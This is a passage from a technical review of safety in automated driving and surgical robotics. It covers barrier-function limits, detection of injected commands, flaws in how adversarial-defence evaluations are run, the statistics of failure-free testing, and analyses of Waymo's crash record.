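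Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with sensing errors by requiring at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They claim this makes a target of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour testable with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving instead of a billion. As a rough check, two independent subsystems that each fail in one hour out of 32,000 would both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. If 5% of their failures share a cause, they would both fail about once in 630,000 hours. Gottschalk and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that developers can assume independence.

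### Forbidden regions and force limits in surgery

A surgical robot can have similar built-in limits on its movements. *SlicerROS2* (2025) describes virtual fixtures, which use the robot's motors to keep a surgeon's instrument out of a critical structure or guide it along a path. The surgeon feels resistance at the software boundary. The robot can enforce the same boundary on a learned policy by rejecting any command to cross it.

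*Safety-Ensured Robotic Control Framework for Cutting Task Automation in Endoscopic Submucosal Dissection* (2025) warns that virtual fixtures often act abruptly at the boundary and lack a formal guarantee. It proposes a control barrier function for a robot that cuts out early tumours in the digestive tract. In its simplest form, if h is the instrument's distance from the forbidden region, the controller requires

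speed towards the region ≤ αh

With α = 2 per second, the instrument may approach the boundary at 10 mm/s from 5 mm away, but at only 2 mm/s from 1 mm away. The permitted speed falls to zero at the boundary, so an instrument that stays within the speed limit never crosses the boundary.

A force limit doesn't require a map of the anatomy. In *Characterization of Constraints in Flexible Unknown Environments* (2026), a robot moved an object held by springs towards a target and stopped early when continuing would have taken the force above 25 newtons. This was a bench test without tissue. A force limit can reduce the risk of tearing a structure by pulling on it. But a sharp blade can cut a vessel with very little force, so a robot that cuts needs both kinds of limit.

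### Detecting and blocking false commands

An attacker can also change the signals that such limits rely on. *Integrity Detection and Characterization of Malicious Injections in RAVEN II* examines attacks on three signals: the position the surgeon asks for, the torque sent to a motor, and the joint position the robot reports back. The torque attack bypasses the software's safety checks because it enters after them. The researchers added false values to recordings of normal movement and looked for the smallest change a monitor could distinguish. They took 1 mm at the instrument tip as the largest acceptable deviation. They did not report detection rates at a chosen alarm threshold.

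Comparing the requested position with the reported one detected torque changes starting at 0.53 mm. It detected changes to the requested position only starting at 2.85 mm, because the robot follows the false request and the two positions soon agree again. Comparing motor torque with reported movement detected false joint positions starting at 0.81 mm but could not detect the other two attacks. A learned detector did better on sudden jumps in the reported position, detecting them starting at 0.14 mm, but it detected gradual changes only starting at 1.3 mm.

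These figures mean that an altered stretch of data scores higher than a clean one 90% of the time, but ranking the two is much easier than raising a useful alarm. The monitor makes 15,850 decisions an hour, so even a 0.1% false-alarm rate would produce about 16 false alarms an hour. With false alarms capped, the learned detector had no workable threshold for false joint positions, whether the change was sudden, gradual or random.

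The detector's other weakness is that, by the researchers' formula, it misses any drift slower than 0.77 degrees a second, or nearly 6 mm a second at the tip. The researchers added an hourly check against an external sensor, which could detect a drift of 0.65 mm. A slow attack lasting ten seconds or a minute still seems able to evade both, since it could end before the next hourly check. An attacker who understands how the robot's cables are linked can also evade the hourly check by altering two signals together.

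Cryptography can block many false messages to the robot or the car. With message authentication, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short tag from each command and a running counter, and the receiver rejects any command whose tag or counter is wrong. A random guess at a 24-bit tag succeeds about once in 17 million tries. Encryption hides the contents of a message but doesn't by itself prove who sent it. A car should check the signature on each update and refuse older versions with known flaws.

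Message authentication does not help if the attacker controls a computer that holds the key, or changes the torque command inside the robot's control computer. It also cannot detect a false laser pulse, which carries no tag to check, or prevent an attacker from delaying or blocking genuine messages.

### When stopping is not safe

A car whose sensors have become unreliable can usually slow down and stop, preferably off the road. Stopping in a traffic lane is riskier because another driver may hit the car from behind, and the same problem may stop many cars at once. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights, and Waymo robotaxis stopped and blocked streets. Waymo said its cars could cross junctions without working lights but sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and that a surge in these requests caused delays.

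The best fallback for a surgical robot depends on the point in the operation. A surgeon can usually continue by hand if the robot halts between stitches. But if the needle is halfway through the wall of a bleeding vessel, holding still leaves the bleeding untreated, and pulling back may tear the wall. The patient's breathing also moves the tissue against a stationary instrument. With today's surgeon-controlled robots, the surgical team can take over, but this takes time. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues reviewed 10,624 adverse-event reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013 and found that in 7.3% of them, the team had switched to surgery without the robot.

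### How fast and how well people take over

In 2019, Bo Zhang and colleagues analysed 129 experiments on driver takeover. The average takeover time was about 2.7 seconds, but averages in individual experiments ranged from 0.7 to almost 20 seconds. Drivers were slower when they had been holding a phone or looking at something else. When Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton gave drivers in a simulator no reason to hurry, they took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over.

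Drivers who have put their hands back on the wheel may still drive poorly at first. In a simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after taking over. People who supervise a system that rarely fails may also stop paying attention. According to US crash investigators, the operator of the Uber test car in Tempe had been looking at a phone and looked back at the road about a second before the impact.

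Researchers have measured takeovers by surgeons much less. In Jin and colleagues' study, students watching a robot under attack took about two to six seconds to notice a problem, and they did not have to correct it. The RAVEN II researchers estimate that their monitor could give a warning at most tens of milliseconds before a gradual change becomes large enough to detect. No surgeon can react in that time, so the warning would have to trigger an automatic stop.

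### A correct rule with the wrong facts

All these limits depend on what the system perceives. *The missing link* (2021) describes how repeated errors in locating an oncoming vehicle can produce a wrong speed estimate and lead a car into a dangerous left turn. A filter that used the same estimate would approve the turn. In gallbladder surgery, if a network confuses the two ducts, a forbidden region will protect the duct the surgeon wants to cut and leave the other exposed.

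Engineers can allow for an error if they know its limits. If the distance sensor never overestimates distance by more than 10%, the car in the earlier example can keep a measured distance of 44.4 metres instead of 40.4. With good uncertainty estimates, the car could adjust this margin to the conditions. But a margin doesn't help if the sensors miss another car completely.

A fallback can cause harm for the same reason. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over. It then drove forward with the woman underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

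## How can a gain over the best existing method be shown?

Almost every defence described so far beat some older method in its developers' own tests, but this does not prove that the new defence is better. The developers may have used more training data than the older method did, attacked their own network too weakly, or run so few trials that the difference arose by chance.

### What has to be equal

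A fair comparison gives the new method and the existing one the same data, the same amount of computing for training and tuning, and the same time to process each frame. Suppose a team reports that its new detector misses 20% fewer pedestrians in fog than a published one. If the new detector was trained on twice as many images, the gain may come from the extra images. If the team tried 50 settings for its own detector and left the old one on its defaults, part of the gain may come from the tuning.

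The baseline should be the strongest method available, even if it is simple. For a new smoke defence, the comparison should include at least retraining on smoky video, which removed nearly all of the loss in Ding and colleagues' tests. Running another team's method can be difficult, though. For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers that describe defences against altered images and link to code. They got the code to work for only 46, mostly because the rest relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. A team that can't run a method may copy its score from the original paper, but that score may come from different data or a different attack.

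For tests under attack, the team should set the threat model before it sees any results. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) ask for specific claims, such as 90% accuracy when an attacker with full knowledge of the network can change each pixel by up to 0.031 of the brightness range. They also object to artificial limits on the attacker's computing time, because a defence that makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one is no more robust. Live video is a partial exception, as the slow frame-by-frame attacks on surgical policies showed.

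The team should keep some corruptions and attacks out of training and use them only in the final test. The score should also measure something close to the actual harm, such as how often a car detects a pedestrian too late to stop, or how often the network marks the wrong duct for cutting in gallbladder surgery.

### Eleven patch defences on one test

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows how much these choices matter. It compares 11 defences against adversarial patches, which are patterns that can hide a person from a detector. Results from earlier studies were hard to compare because the studies used different attacks, settings and patch positions. Zheng and colleagues made 94 patches with 13 attack methods and tested the defences with 11 detectors.

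The table gives results for four of the defences against patches that hide people. The score is average precision, which accounts for both missed people and false detections, with a maximum of 100. The worst score is each defence's lowest across all combinations of detector and attack.

| Defence | Mean score | Worst score |
|---|---|---|
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
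| LGS | 71.6 | 29.6 |

Without a defence, the mean is 30.7. The top three defences have nearly the same mean, but their worst scores differ by up to 15 points. PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, so a car that processes ten frames a second couldn't use it. On printed patches filmed with a phone, several other defences overtook PAD because it sometimes misidentified people as patches.

NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but attacks had the lowest success rate against NutNet. Some earlier studies judged defences only by how well they located patches, and NutNet is average by that measure.

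Zheng and colleagues then retrained three defences on their own data. One of them, Adyolo, scored between 71 and 79 against five kinds of patch included in the training data, but only 22 and 38 against two kinds left out. Testing it only on the five included kinds would have made it look far more dependable.

The photographs are general pictures of people, so the scores don't show how a car's detector would perform on the road. The comparison is still more informative than the 11 original papers, because it tested the defences against the same attacks.

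### Masked gradients

An equal comparison still misleads if the attack is weak. Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss. In gradient masking, a defence makes this gradient zero, random or misleading, so these attacks fail even though harmful changes to the input still exist.

This can happen by accident. In the earlier softmax example, scores of 4 and 1 gave a confidence of 95%, and the gradient of the usual training loss is proportional to the remaining 5%. Multiplying both scores by 10 changes no decision but shrinks the remainder to about 10⁻¹³, which a computer may round to zero at ordinary precision. Projected gradient descent then has no gradient to follow, and the network appears robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found a published network with this problem, and dividing its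 scores by a constant made the attack much more effective.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose developers claimed protection against an attacker with full knowledge. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. The claims for the other two, which used adversarial training, held up.

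The seven defenses masked the gradient in three ways. Some included a step such as rounding, which has no useful gradient, so the attacker substitutes a smooth function when calculating the gradient. Others changed the image or network at random, so the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. A third group passed the image through such a long chain of calculations that the gradient vanished or exploded. The attacker can approximate that chain or restate the problem to avoid it.

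One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each brightness value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% under attack. Athalye and colleagues cut this to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached by itself. The original results already suggested that 80% was too high. That figure came from an attack that used full knowledge of the defence, which should do at least as much damage as an attack without it, yet attacks calculated on a different network had lowered accuracy to 67%.

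### Thirteen more defences

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with an adaptive test, an attack designed for that particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen defences it selected from leading conferences.

One of these, k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient gives little information about the output beyond the next jump. Its developers reported 50.0% accuracy under attacks of 20 to 40 steps. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random variations of each image and reduced the accuracy to 0.16%.

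Another defence was a monitor that flagged an image if adding noise changed the network's scores in an unusual way. Its developers reported that it caught 71% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues altered each image until the network's scores resembled those for an ordinary picture of another class. After they refined this attack once, the monitor caught none of the altered images.

Tramèr and colleagues selected the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for published defences in general. But all thirteen had passed peer review, and most of their developers had tried to attack them. The developers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it properly to the new one.

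### Good practice in 2026

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack, the set of attacks used to compute the RobustBench scores, to need no manual tuning. Two of its four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size. One of these uses a ratio of differences between the model's output scores as its loss, so multiplying every output score by 10 does not change the loss. The third attack searches for the smallest input change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth tries random square-shaped changes without using gradients.

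In tests on over 50 published models, AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but two models, and a version that needs slightly more computation did so for all but one. For 13 models, the drop was more than 10 percentage points. Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test rather than a final one. The RobustBench leaderboard therefore also shows the best known accuracy for each model, as *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes, so a stronger attack can correct a model's listed accuracy.

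Researchers still need adaptive attacks. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) cites a 2019 checklist that includes adaptive attacks, several kinds of attack, and proof that each has run long enough to stop improving. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) warns that robust accuracy remains very sensitive to attack settings. The choice of attack software also needs testing, and *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) describes a public ranking for that purpose.

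Some results are warning signs of gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- a one-step attack does better than one with many steps;
- a black-box attack does better than a white-box one;
- random guessing finds harmful changes that the gradient attack missed;
- allowing larger changes doesn't make the attack more successful;
- an attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images.

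The last sign is easy to check, because an attacker who may replace the whole image should always be able to fool the network. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of networks that read voting ballots, accuracy was still 16% under one such attack, so the attack itself was at fault. The absence of warning signs is weaker evidence, because the five signs don't cover every case of masking (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, 2022).

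When a team runs several attacks, it should count an image as correct only if every attack failed on it. Suppose two attacks each fool the network on 30% of images, but never on the same image. Accuracy is 70% under each attack alone, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image reduces it to 40%.

Claims that a defence works and claims to have broken one both need independent testing. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) lowered the robust accuracy of a new defence from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10. The first version of the report was wrong because a programming error made the changes to the images ten times larger than allowed.

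Tramèr and colleagues argued that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues tested this with language-model agents, and the best agent broke 21% of real defences in March 2025. Models have improved greatly since, so an automated attack may now be a useful first check, but a failed attack would be only weak evidence that a defence works. Talluri found in April 2026 that no single procedure yet covers every kind of masking in systems that combine several sensors or include randomness.

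### What a clean record proves

Suppose a system completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of such a run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. A higher failure rate would produce a run with no failures less than 5% of the time.

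Ten operations without a failure are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 30% (26% without the approximation). According to Lohn, the strictest level of the general safety standard IEC 61508 allows a rarely used system about one failure in 10,000 uses. Demonstrating that takes 30,000 uses without a failure. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes 4.7, and the test needs about 47,000 uses. For the strictest automotive class, at 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, a test without failures would take 300 million hours, or 34,000 years for a single car.

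### Nine out of ten against six out of ten

In Jin and colleagues' telesurgery study, one policy succeeded in nine of ten trials on clean images and six of ten under the fixed pattern. The 95% confidence interval, a range of success rates compatible with the data, is 55% to almost 100% for the first result and 26% to 88% for the second.

Fisher's exact test compares the two. If the attack made no difference, the five failures would fall at random among the 20 trials, which can happen in 15,504 ways. In 4,704 of these, the split is at least as uneven as nine successes against six, in either direction. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large by chance alone, is 4,704/15,504, or 0.30. The same policy had no successes in ten trials under the frame-by-frame attack. Comparing nine successes with none gives a p-value of about 0.0001, so ten trials per condition are enough to detect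 an effect that large.

Small differences between rare errors need far more data. To distinguish error rates p₁ and p₂, each method needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent cases. The 1.96 limits the chance of declaring a difference when there is none to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (called the power) of detecting a real one. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, n is about 4,700. As a rule of thumb, showing that a method halves a small error rate p takes about 47/p cases per method, so for an error rate of one in 10,000 it takes 470,000.

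Testing both methods on the same cases can reduce the number needed, because only cases where the methods disagree help show which is better. If the new method makes half of the old one's errors and no others, about 1,600 shared cases are enough in the first example. If their errors are unrelated, each method needs as many cases as it would in separate tests.

### Fifty thousand frames from fifty patients

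These formulas assume independent cases, but a network tends to repeat its errors in frames from the same operation. If errors in two frames of the same video have a correlation ρ, then m frames are worth only

m / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 1,000 frames per patient and ρ = 0.1, each patient contributes the equivalent of ten. A test on 50,000 frames from 50 patients then has the weight of about 500 independent frames, and separating 1% from 0.5% would take roughly 470 patients per method. Recording more frames of the same patients barely helps, because each can never contribute more than 1/ρ, or ten.

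An honest confidence interval comes from resampling whole patients:

1. Draw 50 patients at random from the 50, allowing repeats, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take all the frames of each patient drawn and calculate the difference between the two methods' error rates.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval, and if it includes zero, the data don't establish a gain.

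For driving, the unit is a route, or a day if all of that day's routes shared the same weather. Resampling needs a reasonable number of units. Ding and colleagues' test set has three recorded motions, which allow only ten different samples, too few for a useful interval. Training also adds variation, because the same method produces a slightly different network from each random starting point. A team should train each method several times and report the spread of results.

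### Leaderboards and leaks

If 100 equally good methods each have a true accuracy of 75% and are tested on 1,000 images, the best will score about 78% by luck, assuming their errors are unrelated. On a shared test set, errors overlap and the effect is smaller, but developers can also adjust their methods after seeing each score. Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked for this in 2019 by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the better models mostly stayed ahead. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that years of repeated testing had caused little of the drop. Surgical test sets are often far smaller, so this finding may not apply to them.

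Leakage, in which test data influence training, can do more harm. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) lists it among known problems with machine-learning tests, along with scores that don't predict usefulness and wrong labels that distort rankings. If a team divides surgical frames at random, almost every test frame will have a near-copy in the training set, taken from the same operation. The network can then score well by memorizing patient-specific details. The team should keep each patient's frames, and preferably each hospital's, on the same side of the split.

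The patch benchmark illustrates the same risk. Its 94,000 images come from applying 94 patches to test photographs, or 1,000 photographs per patch. If every patch was applied to the same 1,000 photographs, a random split would put copies of most of them on both sides. A large general model poses another risk because its pretraining data may include public test images.

A better overall score can hide a group for which the new method is worse, just as the 1% average hid the fog errors. Suppose an old detector misses 2% of pedestrians both by day and by night. A new one misses 1.2% by day and 4.2% by night, and 10% of the test cases are at night. The overall miss rate falls from 2% to 1.5%, but the miss rate at night more than doubles. A team should name the groups that matter before testing and collect enough cases of each, since the sample sizes above apply to each group separately.

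### A checklist for a claimed improvement

1. Is the baseline the strongest current method, and did the team run it again under the same conditions?
2. Did both methods get the same training data, tuning effort, computing power and time per frame?
3. Did the team state in advance what the attacker knows and can change?
4. Did the final test include corruptions or attacks that neither method had trained on?
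5. Did someone design an attack for this defence, preferably an outsider, and does an unlimited attack bring accuracy down to zero?
6. Does the score measure something close to harm, such as pedestrians detected too late?
7. How many independent patients, routes or trials are there, and does the confidence interval for the difference exclude zero?
8. If there were no failures, is 3/n below the failure rate that the use requires?
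9. Could the same patient, road or photograph appear in both training and test data?
10. How do the methods compare in the worst condition, and on clean inputs?
11. Can others obtain the code and the trained network and repeat the test?

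## What do road data show about the safety of automated driving?

Waymo's robotaxis have driven about 271 million miles without a human driver, with far fewer injury crashes than people have on comparable streets. That distance is still too short to establish how often they are involved in fatal crashes. Defects that rarely cause a crash are also hard to detect from average crash rates.

### How many miles would prove a low death rate?

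*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculated how far an automated fleet would have to drive to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. The benchmark was the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure bound explained earlier, the fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show this with 95% confidence. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

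A death lengthens the test. If k deaths occur, the largest expected number m that is still compatible with the result solves

e^(−m) × (1 + m + m²/2 + … + mᵏ/k!) = 0.05

The solution is 3.0 for no deaths, 4.7 for one and 6.3 for two. Dividing by the human death rate gives 275, 435 and 578 million miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the death rate itself to within 20% would require about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

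*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates in the billions use the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. It proposes a different method for cases with zero to ten fatal crashes. The objection doesn't affect the figure of 275 million, which Kalra and Paddock derived without the normal distribution.

All these calculations assume that the failure rate stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. In *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, Jang (2026) describes each release as an abrupt change in the risk an insurer covers. Waymo's total grew by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, so even at that pace a single version would need about 16 months to cover 275 million miles. If a new release introduces a fault, the older versions' good record can hide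 it for a long time.

### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo reports 271.3 million rider-only miles through June 2026. Compared with its human benchmark, it had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle. The next table shows injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Miles (millions) | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
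|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

Much of the difference between a 65% and a 90% reduction comes from the benchmark, which varies more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's own rate varies fairly little.

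The improvement also depends on the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from the benchmark, and 7 with pedestrians, compared with 93. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes.

The figure for serious injuries is based on very few crashes. A 95% reduction that amounts to 55 fewer crashes implies that Waymo had about 3, compared with 58 at the benchmark rate. A count of 3 gives an exact 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8 for Waymo's expected number of crashes, which corresponds to a reduction of between 85% and 99%. This range accounts for chance in Waymo's count but not for errors in the benchmark.

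An earlier edition of Waymo's figures, from March 2026, gave a 92% reduction and 35 fewer serious-injury crashes, which also implies that about 3 occurred. The count therefore appears not to have risen over roughly 100 million further miles, in which about 20 such crashes would be expected at the benchmark rate. This may be due to improvement or luck. But some recent crashes could still be added, because Waymo confirms serious injuries from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" until it gets one.

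### Fatal crashes

Waymo doesn't list fatal crashes separately because it considers its mileage too small for a statistically significant comparison. According to news reports, at least two people have died in crashes involving its driverless cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo, and another vehicle then hit the rider. Waymo's cars don't appear to have caused either crash, but the statistics include crashes regardless of fault. Both are probably among the three or so crashes in the serious-injury category.

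Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide figures for a rough comparison in *Rise of the machines*. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation funded by US insurers. In the areas they studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on roads other than freeways. That is 2.2 per 100 million miles, about twice the national death rate, partly because a fatal crash between two cars counts once for each car. At this rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271.3 million miles.

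If six fatal crashes is the right expectation, the probability of two or fewer is about 6%. Two fatal crashes suggest that Waymo's rate is lower than the human rate, but the evidence falls just short of the usual 5% threshold. The calculation also ignores differences in the roads and years compared, and any further fatal crash would weaken the evidence.

### How the human benchmark is built

Waymo calculates human drivers' crash rates from state police crash records and state traffic data on mileage for the counties where it operates. It excludes human freeway driving because its own freeway mileage is still limited, so the results apply to surface streets.

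Each crash counts once for every vehicle in it, because an automated fleet records the crashes of each of its vehicles, while public statistics often count a collision between two cars only once. In 2022, the US had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the 1.9 figure would make the fleet look much less safe than it is.

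Waymo then adjusts for where its cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 1 in its suburbs, and drive 20% of their miles in the centre. The city's average is 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × 1 = 2. If robotaxis drive 70% of their miles in the centre, the fair benchmark is 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 1 = 4.5. A fleet with 1 injury crash per million miles would have a crash rate 50% below the city average but 78% below the fair benchmark.

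The last adjustment is for crashes that people don't report to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so Waymo raises the injury benchmark accordingly. Without this step, the benchmark would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 and the reduction from 82% to 74%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments, for which it has no suitable estimate, so it probably slightly understates the reductions in those crashes.

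Teoh and colleagues at IIHS estimate that human drivers in San Francisco have 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, less than a fifth of Waymo's benchmark of 6.71. Underreporting explains a factor of about 1.5 of this difference. Most of the rest probably comes from geography, since the IIHS team used the whole urban area and Waymo gives more weight to the streets its cars use most. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is still 47% below the lower benchmark, so the conclusion that it has fewer injury crashes holds, although the exact reduction is open to dispute.

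### Objections and Waymo's replies

The average human crash rate includes crashes by impaired and distracted drivers, so a lower rate doesn't show that a robotaxi drives as well as an attentive person. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Both comparisons are legitimate. A city deciding whether to admit robotaxis may care most about the average, whereas a careful driver choosing between a robotaxi and driving would want the comparison with attentive drivers.

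Insurance claims allow a somewhat stricter comparison. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found nine property-damage claims and two bodily-injury claims over 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars. According to Jang's pricing paper, the property-damage rate was 88% below that of all human-driven cars in the same areas, and the bodily-injury rate was 92% below. Compared with recent models with modern safety equipment, the rates were 86% and 90% lower, so differences in vehicle age and safety equipment explain little of the gap. The study does not compare Waymo with attentive drivers alone, and two injury claims are few to base a percentage on.

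Robotaxis also drive many miles empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. Waymo notes that its figures include injuries to people outside its cars, and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain most of the result, although it doesn't show how much they contribute.

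Waymo can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because its mileage data for human drivers are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so an adjustment would favour Waymo if its cars did a larger share of their driving at night than people did. That may be the case, since 41% of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened in the dark, compared with 27% for human drivers.

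Critics can also object that Waymo pools data from every software version. The company says that separating the data by version would make the results less precise, and that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown. It approves each release through a separate internal process and a safety case. None of this shows that the newest version is as safe as the average, but the pooled data do show that Waymo has kept crash rates low through many software changes.

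Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have contributed, because police data leave out untouched vehicles too. For example, it excludes a crash in which a robotaxi stops suddenly and two cars behind it collide without touching it. The same rule applies to human drivers, but it would favour robotaxis if they cause such crashes more often than humans do.

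### What independent researchers found

Waymo's employees have published their method in peer-reviewed journals, and anyone can download the data to repeat the calculation, but the company chose the method and supplied the mileage. Teoh and colleagues instead started from 977 Level 4 vehicle crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed cases that weren't on a public road, weren't real crashes or happened under manual control, along with two whose descriptions were too incomplete to judge.

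The researchers then read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. At least two of the three had to agree, and they discussed the other cases until they agreed. They counted doubtful cases as reportable, which makes the result less favourable to the automated cars. Only 22% met the standard, because companies had to report even light scrapes.

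Waymo was the only company with published driverless mileage. Its cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. This rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60 to 75%), and the rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. These figures are close to Waymo's own, although the IIHS team did not adjust for unreported human crashes or for which streets Waymo used within each city.

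Estimates for the smaller groups are much less certain. In Phoenix, Waymo's cars crashed 76% less often per mile than human drivers. The gap was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where Waymo had few miles, the rates were about the same. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher, but that figure is based on only three crashes, and the interval runs from 62% lower to 269% higher. Waymo's newer data show 9 injury crashes with cyclists, where 65 were expected. These data are better evidence because they cover more than five times the distance, although they come from the company.

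Waymo's cars rarely rear-end other vehicles. In two-vehicle collisions, they did so twice and were rear-ended 13 times. They were rear-ended at a rate 40% below the human rate, but the interval around that estimate just includes no difference. The data therefore don't support the suspicion that robotaxis are rear-ended more often than human-driven cars because they brake abruptly.

In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" and that current federal data aren't good enough to monitor a large expansion. According to Claims Journal (2026), Teoh also limits the finding to the areas where Waymo operates. The finding doesn't extend to other companies. Cruise had 41 reportable driverless crashes in the same period, but its crash rate can't be calculated without its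 mileage.

### A comparison without mileage

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) works around the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types. Jang used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort companies' crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes. The comparison with human drivers covers 828 automated-vehicle crashes from 2021 to 2024, including those with a safety driver, but the main results use only the driverless crashes.

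Under every definition tested, two types of crash made up a smaller share of automated cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. The share was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path, and 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for single-vehicle crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit, while human drivers hit and are hit equally often.

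These ratios do not show whether automated vehicles crash more or less often. If a fleet's rear-end crashes doubled and nothing else changed, its share of single-vehicle crashes would fall even though the fleet had become more dangerous. But the results are consistent with the mileage studies, which found especially large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

Jang also measured the effect of empty cars. Someone was injured in 66% of the human crashes, 28% of all the driverless crashes, and 44% of the driverless crashes with a passenger on board. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap in how often a crash injures someone, not 42% of Waymo's safety advantage.

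Another of Jang's checks is a reason for caution about studies based on the companies' own written descriptions of crashes, including the one by IIHS. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated vehicle had hit the other one, but the language model classified only 7 of them that way from the text. Jang therefore used the contact points for his rear-end result. He is the paper's only author, and it has not yet been peer reviewed.

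### Floods, construction zones and school buses

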